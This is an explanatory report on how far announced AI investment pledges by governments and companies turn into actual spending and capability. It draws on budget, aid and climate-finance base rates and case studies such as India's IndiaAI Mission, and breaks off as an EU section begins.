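# Do announced AI investment pledges predict actual spending and capability gains?

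## What an AI investment pledge is, and the steps from headline to capability

An AI investment pledge is a public announcement that one or more governments or companies will invest a stated sum in artificial intelligence, whether or not anyone is obliged to pay it. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) found that these state-backed funds, which combine public money with money from other investors, had raised 4.76 trillion of their 11 trillion yuan target by early 2020. Alphabet and Meta each spent more on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025 than they had forecast at the start of that year.

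Forecasters and policymakers often treat both kinds of figure as money already spent. The headline figure, the sum named in an announcement, is an upper or lower estimate of spending that has yet to happen, and its accuracy depends first on who made the announcement.

### Who announces, and who has to pay

A minister can announce an investment quickly, but in most countries no department owes anyone the money until the legislature grants an appropriation, which is permission to spend a given amount in a given period. A later government can also cancel the investment. In March 2023 the UK government announced £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second) and a computing service for AI researchers. By August 2024 its successor had cancelled the supercomputer, which Coveney and Highfield (2024) attribute to political whim in *The UK can't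 continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*.

Cities and provinces tend to announce totals made up mostly of money they hope to raise from outside investors. The agency behind a Chinese guidance fund sets a target, pays part of it from its own budget and looks for outside investors to supply the rest, usually 70 to 80 per cent. Those investors owe nothing until they sign up. One provincial fund in Zhejiang planned to put 1 billion yuan into a fund with a total size of 10 billion, so the total was ten times the planned provincial contribution. The outside money is not necessarily private, because many of the investors are state-owned companies and state-run banks, as Luong and colleagues point out.

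A single company usually announces its plans as a forecast of capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. This forecast, called guidance, is not binding. Meta (2025) warned alongside its forecast for that year that such statements "are only predictions", and Alphabet's managers began the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) by disclaiming any duty to update theirs. A company does have to honour a purchase commitment, which is a signed contract to buy goods, capacity or energy later.

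Consortium pledges are the hardest to hold anyone responsible for. The best-known example is Stargate, which S&P Global (2025) describes as an initiative of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build very large AI data centres, starting with one in Abilene, Texas. In a venture like this, each partner is responsible for the contracts it signs itself, and quite possibly no partner or combination of partners owes the total.

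### What happens between the announcement and a better model

For a pledge to improve AI capability, someone has to approve or contract the spending, raise the money, pay it out, build something that works, and use it for training and research. Models then have to perform better as a result. The documents that give evidence of each step differ depending on whose money it is.

| Step | Evidence for public money | Evidence for company money |
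|---|---|---|
| Announced | Speech, strategy paper, press release | Press release, capex forecast |
| Approved or contracted | Appropriation | Signed contract; purchase commitments in the notes to the accounts |
| Raised | Capital that investors have paid into the fund | Operating cash flow, share sales, borrowing |
| Spent | Outturn: a government's final accounts of actual spending | Cash-flow statement |
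| Built and running | Completion and grid-connection records, site photographs | The same |
| Used for training and research | List of projects with time on the machine | Research computing costs in the accounts |
| Visible in model performance | Test results of models trained on the machine | Test results of the company's models |

**Approved or contracted.** Legislatures can approve less money than ministers announced, or spread it over more years. Contracts look firmer, but a lot depends on the exit clause. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so at any given time Anthropic is committed to only about three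 months of fees, or under $4 billion. Its other contracts seem to be stricter. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, count at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the company's prospectus, much of which it owes regardless of how much capacity it uses.

**Raised.** A very profitable company can mostly skip this step. Meta's operations brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025, well above its capex, though it also borrowed almost $30 billion that year. Guidance funds cannot skip it, and in 2020 they still had more than half of their target left to raise. Anthropic is somewhere in between. It told prospective shareholders that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and many of its customers can cut their usage with little or no notice.

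**Spent.** Luong and colleagues found that much of what guidance funds raise is never invested. Spending figures also depend on what is counted and when. Meta (2026) reported capex of $72.2 billion for 2025, made up of $69.7 billion in purchases of property and equipment and $2.5 billion in payments on leases that work like purchases. The purchases line alone is therefore lower than the capex figure Meta forecasts and reports. At the end of 2024, Meta also had $7.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it had not yet paid for. Contract, delivery and payment can fall in three different years, so any comparison has to use the same one throughout.

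**Built and running.** A data centre can't run until it has chips, cooling and power, so whichever arrives last sets the date. Delay costs more than interest, because the hardware ages while it waits. Meta estimated in January 2025 that certain servers and network equipment would stay useful for 5.5 years. A server that waits a year for a grid connection while newer chips come on the market could therefore lose roughly a fifth of its value to its owner before it is used.

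**Used for training and research.** Companies can use compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, to serve advertisements or answer customers' questions instead of training new models. They seldom publish the split. Anthropic's became public because the company was about to list its shares. Herrera and Kahn report that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. That mix is unusually research-heavy for a company with $16 billion of revenue in six months, and it is not a good guide to the split at a cloud provider that rents out most of what it builds.

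**Visible in model performance.** A training run can disappoint, and a good one may take months to turn into a released model. Performance is usually measured with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and capability indices, which combine many benchmark results into a single score so that models can be compared over time. Gains are hard to attribute to spending, because models also improve when researchers find better methods, and the cause of a rise can't be read from the score alone.

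### The realisation ratio and the spending formula

The realisation ratio is the money spent by a given date divided by the money announced, for the same purpose and the same period. It can exceed one. Alphabet (2025) forecast capex of about $75 billion for 2025 and spent $91.4 billion (Fortune, 2026), a ratio of 1.22. Most mistakes come from mismatched purposes or periods, such as dividing two years of AI spending by a ten-year total for technology in general.

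The ratio looks backwards. To estimate what a new pledge will deliver, one can use a rough formula:

*expected spending by date T = headline × share that is new money × share that is AI × share paid by T*

Each share applies to whatever is left after the one before it.

New money is money that the announcer has not counted in an earlier announcement. Announcers repackage old money often enough to matter. In March 2026, the trade publication Capacity reported that a Guardian investigation had described the British data-centre industry as riddled with "phantom investments" and argued that some of the promised facilities might not be new. Funds that invest in other funds, as some guidance funds do, create a similar risk, because adding up the targets at both levels counts the same yuan twice.

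The AI share of capex depends partly on how AI is defined. Meta told investors that most of its 2025 capex would go to its core business and not to generative AI, which produces text and images. But its core business is advertising, which relies on machine learning to decide who sees which ads. A forecaster interested in frontier models should use the generative AI share, and one interested in demand for chips should probably use something close to total capex.

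The best evidence for the share paid by date T is a payment schedule, if one exists. In November 2026 Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. (This total is wider than Herrera and Kahn's $475 billion, which covers only cloud purchases.) EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion, or 8 per cent, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion, or 50 per cent, before the end of 2030. Without a schedule, one has to use a base rate, meaning how fully and how fast similar promises were kept in the past.

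Suppose a government announces a five-year, $100 billion AI plan (all figures here are invented). Programmes already announced make up $40 billion of it, which leaves $60 billion. Half of that is for AI, and the other half is for roads, power lines and office parks, so the new AI money is $30 billion. Similar plans in that country have paid out half of their money by the end of the third year, so the expected new AI spending by then is $15 billion.

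If each of the three shares is ten percentage points higher, the estimate rises to $25 billion, and if each is ten points lower, it falls to $8 billion. Nobody knows these shares to within ten points on the day of an announcement, so a threefold range is about the best the formula can give. That range is still much more accurate than the $100 billion headline figure.

Suppose that after three years the accounts show $15 billion of spending. That is 15 per cent of the $100 billion headline, which looks very poor, and 50 per cent of the $30 billion of new AI money. But if the plan was to pay the $30 billion in equal instalments over five years, only $18 billion was due by then. The realisation ratio is therefore 83 per cent, and the government is somewhat behind schedule.

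### Unfinished pledges and failed ones

A pledge has failed only if its deadline has passed without the money being paid, or if someone has cancelled it. Even if Anthropic pays every bill on time, it will have paid only 8 per cent of its total commitments after one year, so an analyst can't judge its reliability from that figure.

The guidance-fund figure has this problem. The 43 per cent covers all 1,741 funds operating in early 2020, many of which officials had set up during a boom between 2015 and 2018. Some were only two or three years old and might have gone on raising money. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because Luong and colleagues also collected reports of funds that were having trouble finding investors at all. The total doesn't show how much of the gap comes from slow funds and how much from failing ones. A second study wouldn't necessarily settle this, because the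 total comes from the Chinese market research firm Zero2IPO, and *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) draws mainly on the same firm's data.

The cleaner method is to group pledges by the year they were announced and compare them at the same age, so that funds from 2015 and 2018 are both judged on their fifth year. The drawback is that the groups with complete records are also the oldest, and they may come from a time when funding was easier or harder to raise. A pledge with no deadline can never be counted as missed, so an analyst has to assign one or leave the pledge out.

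### Predicting and causing

A pledge can also be accurate without causing any spending. Meta's capex was $28 billion in 2023 and $39 billion in 2024, and it was clearly going to rise again when the company told investors in January 2025 to expect $60–65 billion. Meta would presumably have bought much the same servers without the announcement. The forecast was useful for predicting spending because it described an existing plan.

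That is enough for a forecaster, but a government that wants credit for the investment, or is deciding whether to pay for more of it, needs to know what would have happened otherwise. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told a parliamentary committee that one of its research programmes aims to "crowd in" £1.5 billion of private spending with £500 million of public money. If the £1.5 billion arrives, the prediction was right. To find out whether the £500 million brought it in, one would have to estimate how much those companies would have spent on research anyway, using their earlier spending or similar companies that got no support.

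Even when AI spending is additional, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) notes that it may displace other investment by pushing up borrowing costs and taking land and materials, so that a data centre goes up where a warehouse would have been. A country's total investment can then rise by less than its AI investment.

### Three questions to keep apart

Budgets and accounts show whether the money is spent, which is the question the formula above is meant to answer. Whether the money buys capability needs separate evidence, because a company can spend everything it pledged and use nearly all of the hardware for advertising. A pledge can also affect rivals. A competing government or company reacts to the headline within days or weeks, long before there are accounts to check, and may raise its own budget in response to a sum that nobody ever pays.

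## How often promises of public money are kept: budgets, aid and climate finance

The share paid by a given date is the hardest part of the spending formula to fill in, because on the day of an announcement nobody has paid anything. Reference-class forecasting estimates that share from similar past promises. The forecaster finds out how much of the money arrived and when, and departs from that record only where there is good evidence that the new case differs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea after noticing that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later applied it to the cost of railways, bridges and tunnels.

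The forecaster should choose the comparison before looking closely at the AI case, because someone who already thinks AI is a bubble will choose the railway mania of the 1840s and an enthusiast will choose electricity. It is safer to choose by facts anyone can check on the day of the announcement: who will pay, how far off the deadline is, whether a legislature has approved the money, and whether it will buy buildings or pay salaries.

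The comparison also has to include cases regardless of how they ended. For *How Governments Report on and Justify Budget Deviations* (International Budget Partnership, 2019), 24 civil society organisations in 23 countries each chose a case in which spending or revenue had repeatedly strayed from the budget. This suits a study of how governments explain deviations, but it can't show how often governments keep to their budgets, because every case is a deviation.

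### Approved budgets

Researchers have measured budgets more thoroughly than any other promise of public money. Much of the data comes from Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA), a programme that scores how well governments manage their finances. PEFA treats spending within 5 per cent of the approved budget as good practice, and a budget missed by more than 15 per cent as a poor guide to actual spending.

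The World Bank's *Do governments adhere to their approved budgets?* used PEFA assessments of 85 countries and territories, published between 2012 and 2024, to compare budgets with actual results in 307 budget years. Governments spent less than the approved total in 68 per cent of those years and collected less revenue than forecast in 63 per cent. Both happened in about half of the years. For each 1 per cent that revenue differed from the forecast, spending differed from the budget by about 0.59 per cent, but revenue explained only 38 per cent of the variation in spending.

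The International Budget Partnership found that 35 countries of different income levels underspent their budgets by nearly 10 per cent on average, and the low-income ones by about 14 per cent. *Strengthening Budget Credibility through External Audits* (UN DESA and International Budget Partnership, 2023) reports this result along with an analysis by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff of 152 countries from 2005 to 2020, in which 73 per cent of countries missed their approved totals by more than 10 per cent, either over or under.

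That appears to conflict with PEFA's *Global Trends in Public Financial Management Performance*, which puts 56 per cent of 80 countries within 10 per cent of plan. The difference is probably partly because PEFA's scoring overlooks one bad year in three, and partly because the IMF sample is larger and includes older assessments. The 20 countries furthest from plan in PEFA's data, which missed by more than 15 per cent in two of three years, were mostly fragile states or small economies. Only 42 of the 607 assessments that PEFA had completed by the end of 2021 were in high-income countries, where many of the big AI announcements come from. A 10 per cent underspend is therefore probably too pessimistic an estimate for the whole budget of a rich, stable government.

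Total government spending, however, is a poor guide to whether a pledge for one programme will be kept. More than two-thirds of the 80 governments departed from their planned mix of spending by 10 per cent or more, so a government can spend almost exactly its planned total while one programme gets half its money. *Budget Execution in Health* reports that poorer countries spend around 85 to 90 per cent of their health budgets, systematically less than the share they spend of their budgets overall. Local governments do worse still. In a separate World Bank comparison of 178 local budgets in 34 countries, from Brazilian states to small Croatian municipalities, spending differed from the budget by more than 15 per cent in almost half of cases and came within 5 points in only one in seven. A forecaster assessing a city's AI plan should start from these local figures.

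The most important distinction for AI is between capital spending, such as buildings and equipment, and current spending, such as wages and subsidies. *Budget Credibility in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Lopez Murphy, Sever and colleagues, 2026) compares budgets with actual spending in 39 countries from 2021 to 2024. Current spending was above budget in 74 per cent of the countries, and capital spending was below budget in 76 per cent. Capital spending typically missed its budget by 1.1 per cent of GDP a year and current spending by 1.5 per cent, but capital budgets are usually much smaller, so the capital miss was larger relative to the budget.

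When money runs short, governments postpone construction before they cut wages, because teachers and soldiers expect to be paid every month and nobody strikes over a power station that hasn't been started. Lopez Murphy and colleagues found that capital spending fell short mainly when tax receipts and foreign grants did, and that budgets went further off course in the year before an election. Governments in sub-Saharan Africa have tighter finances than those making the largest AI pledges, so the size of the shortfall there won't carry over. The order of cuts probably will, which would make a public supercomputer one of the first things to be postponed.

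All of these figures measure spending against approved budgets, but most AI pledges are announced before any vote. A pledge can stall before the money is approved, as the UK's exascale supercomputer did. To apply a 90 per cent rate to a new announcement, a forecaster has to multiply it by an estimate of the share of the pledge that the legislature will grant.

### Aid commitments

Aid is closer to a pledge, since donors promise money to others over several years. But a commitment in aid statistics is a firm written obligation backed by funds, so it is much stronger than a press release.

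Studies differ on how well aid commitments predict what donors pay. Hudson, in *Promises kept, promises broken?*, regressed disbursements (the money donors paid) on commitments, using an updated version of a long-standing aid database. He found that, on average, donors met almost all of their commitments within two years and most of them immediately. Bulír and Hamann (2001), in *How Volatile and Unpredictable are Aid Flows*, had earlier concluded that commitments contained very little information about later payments, or none that was statistically detectable.

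Both could be true. Suppose a donor pays about $50 million a year to the same country and commits $50 million each year. The donor keeps every promise, but last year's payment would have predicted this year's just as well, so the recipient learns nothing new from the commitment. Meta's capex forecast was accurate in much the same way. Differences in method may also explain some of the disagreement between the two papers, and Hudson's average combines sectors with very different records. He found very long lags in infrastructure, which AI data centres resemble more than they resemble food aid. In some sectors, he thought it likely that donors would never meet their commitments in full.

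Some donors also keep their promises better than others. *Analysis of Deviations and Delays in Aid Disbursements*, which covers 22 donor countries from 1970 to 2000, found that they paid out a larger share of pledged aid when they required the recipient to spend it on particular suppliers, normally the donor's own companies. The share was also higher for donors whose governments spent more relative to GDP. Even firm commitments can fail when the donor's finances deteriorate. After the 2008 financial crisis, according to AidData's *Foreign Aid's Commitment Problem*, national parliaments cut aid budgets so deeply that aid agencies had to withdraw pledges they had already made.

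### The $100 billion climate promise

The most famous large pledge of public money in recent decades is probably the one rich countries made at the 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen. They promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, but did not agree on how much each country owed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks the money. By its count, rich countries fell short in 2020 and 2021 and first passed $100 billion in 2022, with $115.9 billion. *Rich countries meet climate aid goal* (Weise, 2026) gives later totals of $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. The countries therefore met the target two years late, and by 2024 they exceeded it by more than a third. Anyone who concluded in 2021 that they would never meet it would have been wrong. The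 OECD was also too pessimistic, having forecast that finance would not reach its 2022 level until 2025.

Whether the countries kept their promise depends on what counts as climate finance. Oxfam and CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* puts the "true value" of the 2022 finance at $28–35 billion, less than a third of the reported figure. Oxfam's later *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* puts the 2024 value at $33–45 billion.

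Loans account for much of the difference. Almost 70 per cent of the reported finance came as loans, and the OECD total includes them at face value, so a loan of $100 million counts as $100 million even though the borrower has to pay it back. Oxfam counts only the grant equivalent, which is what the borrower saves compared with a loan at market rates. If the $100 million loan saves the borrower $20 million over its lifetime, Oxfam counts $20 million. It counts a loan at market rates as zero.

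Oxfam also counts less of the money for projects that it thinks have only a little to do with climate. Donors decide for themselves how much of a road or a farm programme to report as climate finance, and some of that money would have gone to the same countries anyway as ordinary aid. *Climate Finance Short Changed* (2026) points out that governments have never agreed on a definition of what counts. Estimates made in good faith can therefore differ by $100 billion a year, which is as much as was promised.

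Public money alone exceeded the $100 billion climate finance goal in both 2023 and 2024, though only just. The OECD total also includes private investment that public money "mobilised", for instance when a commercial bank joins a development bank in lending to a solar farm. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that this private part rose by 33 per cent in 2024 to $30.5 billion, while public finance fell by 2.6 per cent to $101.6 billion. In 2022 the total exceeded the goal by $15.9 billion, so if private money that year was anywhere near its 2023 level of about $23 billion, the countries met the goal only because of it. The Copenhagen text allowed for private sources, so counting them is legitimate, but it means that governments did not provide all of the money counted.

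The right way to count an AI pledge depends on the question. If a government lends $1 billion to a data-centre developer, the full amount goes to chips and construction, so a forecast of compute should use the face value. An estimate of what the loan costs the government should use the grant equivalent, which may be a small fraction of that.

The parts of the climate finance promise did worse than the total, much as they do in national budgets. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), support for low-income countries fell from a peak of $11.1 billion in 2022 to $8.4 billion in 2023, before recovering to only $9.6 billion in 2024. A separate promise to double climate adaptation finance between 2019 and 2025 needed an increase of more than $5 billion in its final year. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance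 on private sector and loans* attributes the recent growth in the total to private finance and development banks, not to governments' own direct funding.

Checking whether the goal was met has also been slow. The 2024 figures came out in May 2026, and the OECD plans to publish its final report on the goal in 2027, seven years after the original deadline. The countries have meanwhile set a larger goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, and the first official assessment of progress is due in 2028.

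### Company targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets also provide a large, fairly clean sample of voluntary promises. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 (9 per cent) missed their targets and 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on theirs. The remaining 633 (61 per cent) reached their targets.

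Finnair, Finland's national airline, is one of the 31 per cent. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that when 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the old target. The airline had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

The failure rate depends heavily on how one counts those 320 firms. It is 39 per cent if every vanished target was a miss and 12 per cent if those firms are left out. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because a company that had hit its target would have had good reason to say so. Some firms may also have met their targets only because the pandemic cut travel and production in 2020. Forecasters who check old AI pledges will have the same trouble classifying them, since pledges that nobody mentions any more are seldom formally cancelled.

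Media reports covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their emissions targets, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, news sentiment or the firms' environmental scores. Emissions cuts are not investments and usually lose companies money, so the 61 per cent is a poor guide to capital spending. It is a better guide to what companies do when they have promised something costly to please an audience and nobody will check.

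### What went with delivery

One would expect promises of public money to be kept more often when they have a close deadline, a single payer, a law or contract behind them, and published accounts. Budgets, aid and climate finance differ on all four.

| Promise | Deadline | Who pays | Binding? | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National budgets | One year | One government | Law permits the spending but rarely compels it | Usually public, often late | About 90% spent on average in 35 countries |
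| Aid commitments | Mostly a few years | One donor for each | Written obligation | Public | Almost all paid within two years on Hudson's estimate; infrastructure much slower |
| $100 billion climate goal | Eleven years | A group with no agreed shares | No | Public, about two years behind | Reached two years late |
| 2020 emissions targets | Varied | One company | No | Up to the company | 61% met, 9% missed, 31% disappeared |

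Four cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, and promises with short deadlines also tend to have legal backing. Comparisons within each group are more useful tests.

**Near deadline.** The ordering in the table fits the theory of time inconsistency, in which a policy can look right to the government that announces it and wrong to the one that has to pay for it later. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz, 2026) reviews work on this problem. But infrastructure aid takes much longer than other aid, even with the same donors and the same kind of commitment, so what the money buys probably matters as well as the date. Planning further ahead doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lopez Murphy and colleagues found that countries with medium-term expenditure frameworks, which plan spending several years at a time, kept no closer to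 their planned deficits than countries without them.

A plan that needs someone else's money carries that party's risk as well as its own. The Copenhagen promise is only one case, and its failure to set each contributor's share may or may not be why it ran late. Stronger evidence comes from African budgets that rely on foreign grants. When grants fell short by one standard deviation, which is fairly ordinary, capital spending fell by about 1 per cent of GDP. AI pledges that count on outside investors carry the same added risk. Having a single payer isn't enough to ensure that a promise is kept, as the emissions targets show.

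Legal backing is a weaker guarantee of spending than it sounds. An appropriation lets a ministry spend money but seldom forces it to, so governments can underspend in two years out of three without breaking any law. Parliaments can also take back what they have granted, as they did with aid after 2008. The evidence is better for contracts with someone who will complain if the money isn't spent. Donors paid out more of their pledged aid when particular suppliers stood to get the orders, and a company waiting for an order has a reason and the means to press for the money.

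**Published accounts.** In Lopez Murphy and colleagues' sample, the typical gap between planned and actual deficits was 0.6 percentage points of GDP smaller in countries with above-average PEFA scores. That result is partly circular, because PEFA scores include whether governments stick to their budgets. The gap was also 0.5 points smaller in countries with an independent fiscal council, a public body that checks the government's forecasts, and 0.4 points smaller in those with legal limits on deficits or debt. Well-run governments tend to have all of these things, so it is hard to say which of them narrows the gap. Published accounts let outsiders see when a government misses its target, but the emissions study suggests that being caught may have no consequences.

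Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, asked experts to rate the credibility of countries' climate pledges. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor they examined, while the economic costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained almost none. The countries with the boldest pledges also received the highest credibility ratings. So forecasters shouldn't discount a pledge just because it is large, at least when it comes from a well-governed country.

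These ratings are opinions about delivery, though, and can change with the news. In Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, Lumkowsky says that the United States scored badly partly because the survey finished in 2020, under the first Trump administration, and might have done better a few years later. The London School of Economics (LSE) published a checklist of eight determinants that includes a track record of delivery and no history of policy reversal. Both are easy to look up and bear directly on AI programmes, since a government that has already cancelled one supercomputer could cancel another.

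Of the four features, the evidence here is strongest for having a single payer that already has the money and weakest for legal backing alone. The purpose of the money seems to matter at least as much as any of them, because construction runs late or gets cut in nearly every dataset that separates it out.

### Does profit make AI different?

One objection is that the base rates above are irrelevant to AI, because companies build data centres expecting to profit, whereas nobody profits from paying for climate adaptation in a poor country.

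Public budgets are a poor guide to some company pledges. Alphabet and Meta both spent more in 2025 than they had told investors to expect. A profitable company that pays out of its own cash flow doesn't need a legislature's approval or a donor's money. It can also raise its plans as often as it likes, while an approved budget acts somewhat like a ceiling, although governments exceeded theirs in about a third of the budget years in the World Bank's data. Applying a routine 10 per cent discount to a large cloud company's forecast would have been a mistake in 2025, so the evidence on company spending should be considered separately.

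The argument is weaker when the payer stands to profit less. It does not cover public supercomputers, research grants or subsidies, which governments pay for out of budgets like the ones above. It only partly covers Chinese guidance funds, whose state-owned investors may have motives other than returns. Consortia and young companies that have to raise the money first fall in between, because their backers expect a profit but can change their minds before signing.

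A company that builds because it expects demand will cancel when it no longer expects it, and will do so faster than a ministry with an annual budget to use up. In 2024, private climate finance rose by 33 per cent while public climate finance changed by less than 3 per cent, which hints that private money is more volatile. For an AI pledge that depends on expected returns, forecasters should probably use a wider range, extending both well above and well below the headline figure.

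## National AI programmes: what was announced and what was paid out

Some national AI programmes have now run long enough to compare their plans with the accounts, and the match varies far more than it does for whole government budgets. The European Commission signed research grants worth 93 per cent of its AI target for 2018 to 2020, while India's government spent 3 per cent of the first annual budget for its AI programme. Both figures are easy to misread because governments publish a number at almost every stage between announcement and payment, and two numbers for the same programme and year can differ by a factor of nine.

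### From speech to payment

After a minister announces a sum, the cabinet usually adopts a strategy with a multi-year total, which Indian documents call an outlay. Officials can plan around that total, but they still need an appropriation each year. They then write tenders or calls for proposals, choose the winners, sign contracts or grants, and pay as the work gets done. If this goes slowly, the finance ministry may cut the programme's money before the year ends.

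| Stage | India | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Budget speech, press release | Commission communication | Ministerial statement, Budget speech |
| Plan for several years | Cabinet approval of an outlay | Seven-year budget, and a law for each programme | Spending review |
| Permission for one year | Budget estimate | Annual budget | Main Estimates |
| Change during the year | Revised estimate | Amending budget | Supplementary Estimates |
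| Contract | Tender results, grant approvals | Signed grants and contracts | Contract notices |
| Payment | "Actuals" column of a later budget | Annual accounts | Department's annual report and accounts |

The EU's annual budget authorises signing contracts and making payments separately, and the payments can come years after the contracts are signed. An EU figure for money "committed" is therefore closer to the value of signed contracts than to the amount spent.

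Actual spending on a programme can be found in a later budget, under a budget line whose name may not match the one in the press release. The Government of India's *Expenditure Profile 2025-2026* gives actual spending for 2023–24, the budget and revised estimates for 2024–25, and the new budget for 2025–26. India's financial year ends in March and the budget comes out in February, so the final figure for any year appears about ten months after the year ends. The full figure for 2025–26 should come out in February 2027.

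India's Controller General of Accounts publishes monthly figures much sooner. Business Standard's *Skill development, corporate affairs ministries top H1 FY27 underspenders* (2026) used them to show that only 19 of 47 major ministries had spent more than 45 per cent of their budgets in the first half of 2026–27. These totals cover whole ministries, so they don't show spending on a single AI programme. Parliamentary committees and written questions are usually better for that, because members can ask for one programme's spending by name.

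The most common mistake is to read the revised estimate as money spent. In February 2025, Grover (2025) reported in the Indian newspaper *Financial Express* that the AI programme's actual spending for 2024–25 was ₹173 crore (a crore is ten million). That was the revised estimate, and the actual figure was ₹19 crore. A year later, TICE News' *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the programme had used ₹800 crore in 2025–26. This was also the revised estimate, and the year had two months left.

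Even recorded spending can overstate how much money has reached the people doing the work, because a ministry may count a transfer to an agency as spending while the agency still holds the cash. The Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reported that agencies working for the electronics and IT ministry held ₹3,003 crore of unspent money in February 2026.

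### India: far more chips than planned, hardly any of the money

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with an outlay of ₹10,372 crore (then about $1.25 billion) over five years. The money is meant to cover computing capacity, Indian-built models, datasets, training, start-up funding and safety research. Most of it looks new, because the programme has its own budget line and the ministry's older AI projects sit outside it. The committee published these figures:

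| ₹ crore | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's request | 552 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget | 552 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised estimate | 173 | 800 | |
| Spent | 19 | 257 by 31 December 2025 | |

In the first year, the ministry received all the money it had asked for and spent 3 per cent of it. By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through the five-year programme, it had spent ₹276 crore in total, under 3 per cent of the outlay. According to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng, a personal website that tracks the programme, the agency running IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore by 9 February 2026. This figure may be higher because the ministry released more money in the intervening weeks, or because the reply counts transfers that the agency had not yet spent. Both figures are below 4 per cent of the outlay.

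Slow procurement explains much of the low spending in the first year. According to Grover, the government was still preparing to sign up the companies that would supply the computing hardware. In the second year, 2025–26, finance ministry officials reduced the electronics ministry's funds because IndiaAI, among others, had spent little in the first two quarters. For 2026–27 they gave IndiaAI half of what the ministry had requested.

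If IndiaAI spends all of its revised 2025–26 estimate and its 2026–27 budget, it will have spent about ₹1,800 crore by March 2027, leaving more than ₹8,500 crore for the last two years. Spending the rest would require more than four times the 2026–27 budget in each of those years. The government could extend the programme, but it will almost certainly not pay the full outlay by the original date.

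IndiaAI looks like a success when measured by hardware, though. Menon (2026) reports in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* that the programme aimed for 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and that national capacity had passed 38,000 GPUs by December 2025. The government spent little on this capacity because private cloud companies own the chips and rent them to approved users at agreed hourly prices. The government pays around 40 per cent of the bill, and nothing for chips that nobody rents.

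Veda.ng gives the agreed price of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, as about ₹134 an hour on a one-month contract. If all 38,000 GPUs were H100s and ran all year at that price, the government's share would be roughly ₹1,800 crore, close to the whole 2025–26 budget. But users were running only 7,418 of the 33,099 GPUs that suppliers had committed, according to a letter to suppliers reported by the *Economic Times*. At the same price, those would cost the government about ₹350 crore a year. Many of the chips are cheaper than H100s, so both estimates are probably too high, but the fivefold difference between them comes entirely from the number of GPUs in use.

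GPU-hours are a better proxy for spending than a count of chips. The news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) that the Indian government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August. At H100 prices, the subsidy on those hours would be about ₹50 crore. The 9.3 million can't include the hours given to Sarvam, a start-up building a large language model, which reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Sarvam's subsidy was ₹99 crore on a bill of ₹247 crore, so it seems to have cost the government about twice as much as the 237 projects together.

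It's arguable whether this counts as underdelivery. The government wanted at least 15 to 20 Indian models and has chosen 20 proposals. If it can get those models for less than it pledged, a low realisation ratio is good for taxpayers. But a chosen proposal may not become a finished model, and chips that nobody rents don't train models. For forecasting India's AI capability, the 7,418 GPUs in use matter more than the 38,000 or the ₹10,372 crore.

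The same ministry does not generally have trouble spending its budget. In 2024–25 it spent 102 per cent of its original budget for electronics and IT research. Its National Knowledge Network, which connects universities and government offices, had an original budget of ₹240 crore, received more money during the year and spent ₹490 crore. Both programmes had been running for years and had recipients ready to be paid.

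The ministry initially underspent its semiconductor subsidy budget about as badly as IndiaAI's, for a related reason. Companies receive the subsidies only after they meet agreed targets. Menon found that the ministry spent 9 per cent of the semiconductor budget in 2024–25. According to ThePrint, spending rose from ₹638 crore that year to ₹2,885 crore in 2025–26 as approved projects advanced, but remained a third below the revised estimate.

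### The EU's coordinated plan: grants on target, infrastructure far behind

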